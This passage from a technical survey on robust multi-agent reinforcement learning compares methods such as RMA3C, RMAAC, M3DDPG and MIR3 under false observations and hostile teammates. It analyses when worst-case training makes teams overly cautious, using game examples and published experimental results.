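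The circle of three states shows that this weaker condition is not enough. Suppose we add a second agent whose actions have no effect, and let the attackers report any state as any other. All the listed conditions then hold. In a robust equilibrium, the first agent's policy would need to have the highest worst-attack value from every starting state, because its attacker does as much harm as possible and no other policy does better against that attacker. But Zhang and colleagues proved that the circle has no such policy, so this game has no robust equilibrium. The existence theorem is therefore too strong as stated. Han and colleagues are right that an equilibrium can fail to exist, although their example doesn't show it.

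The existence proof has a gap because it solves a separate game for each true state and then combines the solutions. Two of these games may require different responses to the same observation, and an agent that has only the observation can't tell which game it is in. Han and colleagues also find an equilibrium for each state separately, and they identify this conflict as the reason the solutions may not combine. The problem doesn't arise in an ordinary Markov game, because the agents know the state.

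### Maximising the average over starting states

Han and colleagues propose a goal that can always be met in a finite game with a shared reward. A robust agent policy maximises the worst-case expected state value,

Σ Pr(s₀) × (worst-attack value from s₀),

where Pr(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀. Sun and Zheng's suggestion for single agents, described earlier, uses the same average. In the second game above, the team should always choose the same action if it is more likely to start in state 1, and always different ones if it is more likely to start in state 2. In the first game, a team that always starts in state 2 should always choose different actions, which earns it 100.

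Such a policy exists because the average changes continuously with the agents' action probabilities. These probabilities form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function reaches a maximum on such a set. The proof does not show how to find that maximum, and finding it requires knowing how likely each starting state is.

To search for it, Han and colleagues designed robust multi-agent adversarial actor-critic (RMA3C). It has a central critic Q(s, a), which receives the true state and all actions, and an actor and an attacker network for each agent. One round of training runs as follows:

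1. Each attacker network receives the true state and outputs a shift, and the algorithm pulls the shifted state back into the permitted ball.
2. Each actor chooses an action from its own altered observation, with some noise for exploration.
3. The environment pays the reward r and moves on to s', and the algorithm stores (s, a, r, s').
4. The critic learns from stored transitions, using slowly changing copies of itself, the actors and the attackers to compute its targets.
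5. Twenty steps of gradient descent ascent move the actors towards higher values of the critic and the attackers towards lower ones.

As in RMAAC, the minimum in the maximin problem comes from the attackers' updates, which lower the value that the actors try to raise.

The learning rates may keep the attackers from reaching this minimum. In a maximin problem, the attackers should adapt almost fully to the current actors before the actors change again. But the actors' learning rate is 0.01 and the attackers' is only 0.001, so the attackers may lag behind. The critic would then underestimate the damage a stronger attack could do.

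### What the critics have in common

The methods differ in what they guard against and where they place the minimum:

| Method | Source of error | Where the minimum enters |
|---|---|---|
| M3DDPG | Other agents' actions | Critic's target and actor's update, through one gradient step |
| RMAQ | Observations | The equilibrium used in the Q-learning target |
| RMAAC | Observations | The attackers' updates |
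| RMA3C | Observations | The attackers' updates |

RMAAC and RMA3C resemble the alternating training described earlier for single agents, in that their critics are only as pessimistic as the trained attackers are strong. Neither computes bounds on the actions that false observations could trigger, as WocaR does. A direct extension of WocaR to teams would use the target

r + γ min Q(s', a'₁, …, a'_N),

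with each agent's action ranging over those that an attacker could trigger in s'. It would look like M3DDPG's target, except that the minimum would include agent i's own action and the perturbation sets would limit the choices. The number of combinations would be the product of the agents' separate numbers of reachable actions, so three agents with four each would have 64.

None of these methods has a maximin rule for acting either, so all the protection has to come from training.

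### Where the researchers tested them

Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four environments that mix cooperation and competition. The other two papers use a set of simple simulations, the multi-agent particle environments, in which a few agents move around landmarks on a flat surface. Han and colleagues chose four:

- In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding.
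- In exchange target, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other agent can identify, so they have to communicate.
- In keep-away, one agent tries to reach a landmark while an opponent, who doesn't know which landmark it is, tries to block it.
- In physical deception, two agents spread out over two landmarks so that an opponent can't tell which is the real target.

He et al. also used cooperative navigation, keep-away and physical deception. They added a cooperative communication task and a predator-prey game, and also ran a larger version of the predator-prey game. Their attackers either add a chosen shift to the true state or choose the mean of a random Gaussian shift.

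Both papers' existence proofs assume that all agents share one reward, but in keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey, opponents have conflicting rewards. So results from these games can show how well the algorithms work in practice, but they don't test the theory behind them.

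## Excess caution in teams: the mechanism and the experiments

Agents in a team can be too cautious about their partners as well as about their own sensors. Many cooperative tasks have actions that earn a reward only if every agent takes part. A worst-case critic gives these actions low values, because any partner might fail.

### Why the worst case favours playing safe

The stag hunt is a game with this structure. Two agents each choose between a joint action and a safe one. The joint action gives an agent a reward of 10 if its partner also chooses it and 0 otherwise, while the safe action always gives 4. If false observations make the partner choose the safe action with probability f, the joint action gives an average reward of 10(1 − f), so the safe action is better only if f is above 60%.

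An agent that assumes its partner always fails values the joint action at 0, so it always plays safe. If the partner actually fails 10% of the time, the agent earns 4 instead of 9. The partner then earns nothing from attempting the joint action alone, so playing safe becomes its best choice too, even if it has perfect sensors and an ordinary critic.

Caution can be right in a large team because at least one partner is likely to fail, even if it is unlikely that all of them will. If the joint action needs everyone and each of n partners fails independently 10% of the time, its expected payoff is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 6.6 with four partners and 3.9 with nine. The safe action is therefore better with nine or more partners.

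Suppose false observations mislead each of five agents in 10% of steps, independently of the others. No agent is misled in 59% of steps, one is misled in 33%, two in 7%, and three or more in less than 1%. All five are misled together in only one step in 100,000. RMAAC and RMA3C still train with an attacker on every agent at every step, and M3DDPG prepares each agent for hostile actions from all the others.

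This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. But fog can blind every camera at once, and one person may tamper with all the sensors. If a common cause misleads the whole team in 10% of steps, simultaneous errors are far more common than calculated.

Cooperative learners tend to settle on safe but poor joint actions even without a worst-case critic, a problem researchers call relative overgeneralisation. Early in training, an agent's partner acts more or less at random. If the partner chooses the cooperative action a third of the time, that action earns the agent 3.3 on average, which is less than the safe action earns, so the agent learns to prefer the safe one. The partner then earns nothing from the cooperative action, and both stop trying it.

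With an ordinary critic, the joint action becomes attractive again once the partner chooses it more than 40% of the time. A critic that takes the minimum over the partner's actions keeps the joint action's value at 0 even if the partner joins in 99% of the time, so the action stays unattractive. This worst-case critic gives bad results full weight, which is the opposite of a remedy for overgeneralisation that Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000. In their method, agents assume that a partner's exploration caused a bad result, so they never lower their value estimates after one.

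M3DDPG is less extreme, because it moves the partners' actions only one small step in the harmful direction. Suppose the partner's effort can be anything from 0 to 1, and the joint action pays 10 times that effort. The slope is 10, so a step size of α lowers an assumed effort of 1 to 1 − 10α, and the agent values the joint action at 10 − 100α. The agent joins in if α is 0.05 and plays safe if it is 0.07, so a small change in step size can decide whether the team cooperates.

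An attacker who falsifies observations can stop the partner from joining in only if the partner's policy responds to the altered observation. If the partner chooses the joint action for every observation within the attack budget, an accurate worst-attack critic assigns that action a value of 10, and caution is unnecessary. Training partners to act consistently may therefore help a team more than training each agent to distrust the others.

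### RMA3C with false observations

Han and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on teams with false observations. They compared RMA3C with MADDPG and M3DDPG and, in the two fully cooperative tasks only, with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. The table gives the average reward with correct observations, with random noise, and under the attackers trained alongside RMA3C.

| Method | Cooperative navigation | Exchange target | Keep-away | Physical deception |
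|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −388.6 / −487.7 / −537.6 | −45.8 / −55.8 / −71.7 | −8.80 / −11.21 / −14.72 | 3.03 / 1.24 / −0.95 |
| M3DDPG | −390.9 / −479.0 / −515.9 | −39.6 / −54.4 / −70.7 | −8.54 / −11.28 / −13.51 | 2.12 / 1.30 / −0.70 |
| MAPPO | −381.7 / −523.8 / −572.4 | −37.6 / −86.5 / −109.3 | – | – |
| RMA3C | – / −390.2 / −400.8 | – / −46.2 / −50.2 | – / −9.02 / −9.64 | – / 2.48 / 1.23 |

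RMA3C has the highest reward under both disturbances in all four tasks. However, Han and colleagues did not report its return with correct observations, so these results don't show how much return it loses in that case.

They do allow a rough estimate. If RMA3C does at least as well with correct observations as with random noise, it trails MADDPG by at most 1.6 points (0.4%) in cooperative navigation and 0.55 points (18%) in physical deception. By the break-even formula, RMA3C would then be worth using if attacks occurred in about 1% of episodes in the first task and 20% in the second. The assumption about RMA3C's performance with correct observations is plausible but not certain, since the TCRL agents described earlier earned more under attack than without one. RMA3C also looks worse against MAPPO, which earns 8.6 points more with correct observations in the exchange target task than RMA3C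 does with random noise.

M3DDPG, whose critic takes an explicit minimum over the other agents' actions, shows the clearest measured sign of excess caution. In physical deception, its clean return is 30% below MADDPG's, and it gains only 0.25 points under attack, so it would be worth using only if at least 78% of episodes involved an attack. In exchange target and keep-away, however, M3DDPG has a higher clean return than MADDPG. The loss in physical deception also results from guarding against partners and opponents, not against false observations.

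Two features of the experiment make RMA3C's advantage hard to interpret. RMA3C faced the attackers it had trained with, and a new attacker trained against the finished team might do more harm. The attackers' budget was also large. They could shift each reading by up to 1, and in the standard versions of these environments, agents and landmarks start at coordinates between −1 and 1.

RMA3C's advantage may not come from pessimism either, but from better information during training. Han and colleagues also trained MADDPG while RMA3C's attackers altered its observations. At the end of training, MADDPG averaged −548.8 in cooperative navigation, compared with −401.7 for RMA3C. The attackers no longer changed, so MADDPG could in principle have adapted to them. But if the alterations also reached MADDPG's central critic, that critic had to learn from false states, while RMA3C's critic always received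 the true state.

RMA3C's lead shrinks in a larger team. In cooperative navigation with six agents, the rewards under attack were −3079 for RMA3C, −3122 for MAPPO, −3405 for MADDPG and −3452 for M3DDPG. RMA3C's reward was 30% better than MAPPO's with three agents but only 1% better with six. This is consistent with the idea that preparing for an attack on everyone becomes less useful as teams grow. But training more agents is also harder in general, and we can't separate the two explanations without knowing the returns without attacks.

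### RMAAC with false observations

He and colleagues compared RMAAC with MADDPG and M3DDPG in five environments, including tests with correct observations. Under trained attackers, RMAAC had the highest average reward in every environment except keep-away, where it lost to another method under one of the two types of attack. With correct observations, it beat both other methods only in predator-prey. He and colleagues see this as the usual trade-off between average and worst-case performance, but they show the averages in charts, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

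The trade-off did not appear in a larger predator-prey game with two prey and six predators, where RMAAC had the highest reward with correct observations, with random noise and under attack. This result is less informative than it looks because predators and prey have conflicting goals, so the average reward over all agents can rise when one side plays worse. The two fully cooperative tasks don't have this problem, and with correct observations RMAAC did not have the highest reward in either.

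One of RMAAC's two types of attack, the Gaussian shift, is also close to random noise. The attacker can move the shift's mean by at most 0.5, but its standard deviation is 1, so most of the error is outside the attacker's control. Good results against this attack are therefore weak evidence of good performance in the worst case.

The budget also mattered in training. He et al. trained RMAAC with limits from 0.01 to 2 on the attacker's shift. In all three environments, rewards were similar for limits up to 0.1 and lowest at 2. But these are rewards under attack, so the decline reflects the stronger attacker as well as any extra caution.

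Excess caution is easier to calculate in their two-player game. The best strategies earn 100 when observations are correct, and the coin flips of the robust equilibrium earn 50. In each of those best strategies, only one player's action depends on the state, so if an attacker misleads that player with probability p at each step, the pair earns 100(1 − p). Flipping coins is therefore better only if that player's observation is false more than half the time. If it is false 10% of the time, flipping coins earns 50 instead of 90, a loss of 40 points.

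He et al. tested exactly the range in which the coin flip wins, where attackers change the observation more often than they leave it alone. As attacks became more frequent, the robust equilibrium's reward stayed the same while the other strategies' rewards kept falling. The test confirms that the equilibrium is stable, but it doesn't cover the cases where the equilibrium is too cautious.

RMAAC's average reward rose in all five environments when each actor received its last four observations instead of only the latest. The largest relative gain was 35%, in physical deception (from 5.71 to 7.72), and the smallest was 1%, in cooperative navigation (from −210.4 to −208.2). This is consistent with the single-agent experiments, where agents needed less caution if they could use their history to rule out false readings.

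Neither RMAAC nor RMA3C isolates the effect of a pessimistic critic, because in both, the attackers alter what the actors observe and also lower the values the critic learns. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train the same actors on altered observations with a critic that learns ordinary values, as Venkatesh and colleagues did for a single agent.

Zhou and Liu's RoMFAC (2022) comes closer to showing what a team can achieve without pessimism. It also deals with false observations, but it uses an ordinary critic. The actors learn from their return in the true state and are penalized for choosing a different action when an attacker alters the observation. Zhou and Liu report that RoMFAC resists such attacks and stays competitive without them. This fits the earlier argument that partners who act consistently give each other less reason to be cautious.

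### Does robustness carry over between kinds of error?

Much of the other evidence on excess caution in teams concerns teammates that act wrongly or environments that change. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be careful with that evidence in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. They trained the agents without disturbances, mostly with three ordinary algorithms, and then tested them with 13 kinds of errors in their observations, actions or environment. The main experiments used no worst-case critic.

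Teams that coped well with one kind of error did not reliably cope with another. Results correlated much less across observation, action and environment errors than within each type. Li and colleagues point to EIR-MAPPO, an earlier method whose agents withstood faulty actions but remained vulnerable to false observations. A finding about hostile teammates may therefore not hold for faulty sensors.

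The correlation between errors that affected the whole team and errors that affected one agent was also weak. Li and colleagues use this to explain why M3DDPG, which prepares for small deviations by everyone, fails when one agent deviates a lot. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. They set the budget at 0.1 when all agents had errors and 0.2 when only one did, so the number of agents and the size of the error changed together. They also compared teams that had never trained for either case.

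In their experiments, the versions of each algorithm that cooperated best without errors were usually also the most robust to mild disturbances. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. A designer who expects small sensor errors may therefore get most of the available protection from effective ordinary training, without special caution.

Poor tuning may explain some of the performance losses in undisturbed conditions that researchers blame on caution. Li and colleagues applied the best settings for ordinary algorithms to ERNIE, which trains a team to change its behaviour little under worst-case disturbances. ERNIE's performance rose on average by 89% without disturbances and by 66% with them. Comparisons at default settings may therefore greatly overstate how much robust training reduces performance.

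General advice about observation errors does not hold for every task. Li and colleagues recommend MAPPO over MADDPG for such errors, but in the experiments by Han and colleagues, MAPPO lost more points under random noise. It lost 142 in cooperative navigation and 49 in exchange target, while MADDPG lost 99 and 10.

### Preparing for hostile teammates

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues most directly that treating every agent as an adversary is too pessimistic. It studies uncertain actions, where an attacker takes over one or more agents after training and makes them act as harmfully as possible, while the other agents still have correct observations.

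The number of possible groups of hostile agents grows quickly with team size, and a team of ten has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1023. Some methods train for many of these groups, but then each gets little training. M3DDPG and similar methods train only for the case where all other agents are hostile. According to the paper, this makes policies overly pessimistic or ineffective.

The paper's own method, MIR3, uses neither attackers nor a worst-case critic in training. It changes the reward to

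r − λ I(h; a),

where I(h; a) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions. This measures how much an agent's past observations and actions reveal about what it will do next. If it is zero, the agents behave the same way whatever happens. Penalising it discourages them from reacting to every move of a teammate, so a hostile one can't lead them astray as easily. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this objective gives a lower bound on a combination of normal performance and worst-case performance across all the possible groups.

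The tests covered six StarCraft battles and a task in which ten robots must gather in one place. Once each team was trained, the researchers trained a new attacker against it, which is a harder test than reusing the attackers from training. MIR3 resisted these attacks better than M3DDPG and the other robust methods, and it kept its performance when no agent was hostile.

The agents' behaviour in one of the battles resembles the stag hunt. The ordinary MADDPG team followed the hostile agent forward without shooting and lost. The teams that had trained for hostile partners were rarely misled this way, but they stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time and also lost. Concentrated fire works only if several agents join in, so an agent that expects no help has little reason to try it. MIR3's agents ignored the hostile teammate and continued to coordinate. This is a single illustrated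 battle with the teams under attack, so it doesn't measure how much their caution would reduce their performance in normal play.

Too large a penalty also harms MIR3. In the same battle, small values of λ improved robustness and slightly improved normal performance, but both collapsed when λ rose above 0.0005. An agent with a very high penalty has to ignore its observations, much like the coin-flipping policies that are immune to false observations but earn little reward.

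The worst-case methods were still better than no protection. On real robots, plain MADDPG failed at the gathering task. M3DDPG and the other robust methods did substantially better, although the hostile robot still misled some of their agents. MIR3 earned 14% more reward than the best of them. It also trained faster, taking 0.63 seconds per round in the gathering task, compared with 2.16 for M3DDPG.

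The paper concedes that training against the worst case may work better when there are only one or a few threats to prepare for. Its objection is therefore more to an unrealistic set of threats than to worst-case training itself. The same reasoning should apply to sensors. If a designer knows that only one robot in the team has an unreliable camera, they can limit the attack in the worst-case critic to that robot.

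### One worst case for the whole team

Agents can also be too cautious because each prepares for a different worst case. Suppose two agents deliver goods by separate roads, and at most one of the roads is blocked. A delivery earns 5 by an open road, nothing by a blocked one, and 2 by a detour. If each agent assumes that its own road is the blocked one, both take the detour and the team earns 4. If both take their roads, the team earns at least 5, and 10 if neither is blocked. The two roads can't both be blocked, so preparing for both worst cases lowers the team's guaranteed reward from 5 to 4.

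Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, avoid this by using the worst case for the team's joint action. Their method builds on value factorisation, in which a network combines the agents' separate Q-values into one team value, so that the best joint action results when each agent picks its own best action. They train a worst-case critic, but the uncertainty is in the transition probabilities, not the observations.

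In the simpler of their two versions, the usual probabilities apply with weight 1 − ρ, and anything may happen with weight ρ. If the worst outcome is a failure worth 0, the target becomes

r + γ(1 − ρ) max Q(h', a'),

where h' contains the agents' histories after the next step and a' their joint action. This is the ordinary target with a lower discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the effective discount factor is 0.891. A reward 50 steps away then counts for 0.3% of its size instead of 61%. Too much caution in this critic therefore makes the agents short-sighted.

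Their StarCraft experiment is partly relevant to observation errors. The agents trained with this critic and correct observations, then were tested with random noise in their readings of the enemies' positions. With two different networks, the improvement in win rate over ordinary training first grew and then shrank as ρ increased. Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to overly conservative policies. Short-sightedness may be part of the reason, since winning a battle takes many steps.

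The test used random noise, not a deliberate attack, and its main result is the win rate with noise. It therefore shows that a team can be too cautious even for the disturbed conditions it prepared for, but not how much performance the team lost in noise-free conditions.

In the other experiments, agents controlled heating and cooling in simulated buildings, and the weather changed between training and testing. The table gives the normalised reward after a change of season, then after a change of both season and climate. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are ways of combining the agents' values. GroupDR is an earlier method that trains for the worst of a fixed set of environments. "Total variation" is the second version by Qu and colleagues, which limits the total change in the transition probabilities.

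| Training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 / 0.440 | 0.895 / 0.478 | 0.816 / 0.654 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 / 0.624 | 0.499 / 0.383 | 0.508 / 0.520 |
| Lower discount (ρ) | 0.869 / 0.551 | 0.911 / 0.500 | 0.825 / 0.682 |
| Total variation | 0.898 / 0.627 | 0.916 / 0.520 | 0.861 / 0.733 |

GroupDR with VDN is too cautious for mild conditions. It earns 0.624 in both tests, which is 0.253 less than ordinary training after the mild change and 0.184 more after the severe one. A designer would prefer it only if they expected the severe change in at least 58% of cases. With the other two networks, GroupDR is worse than ordinary training in both tests.

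The total variation version performs better than ordinary training in all six comparisons, so worst-case training does not have to reduce performance under mild changes. However, Qu and colleagues chose its level of caution by testing it in two changed environments, and a designer without such environments might choose a less suitable level.

Qu and colleagues also found that robust training need not lower the reward in the training environment and sometimes raised it. They suggest that it reduces errors caused by each agent acting on its own with only part of the information. Even with correct sensors, an agent in a team is uncertain about what its partners will do, so some caution can help even without an attack. This result is for changed dynamics and may not hold for false observations.
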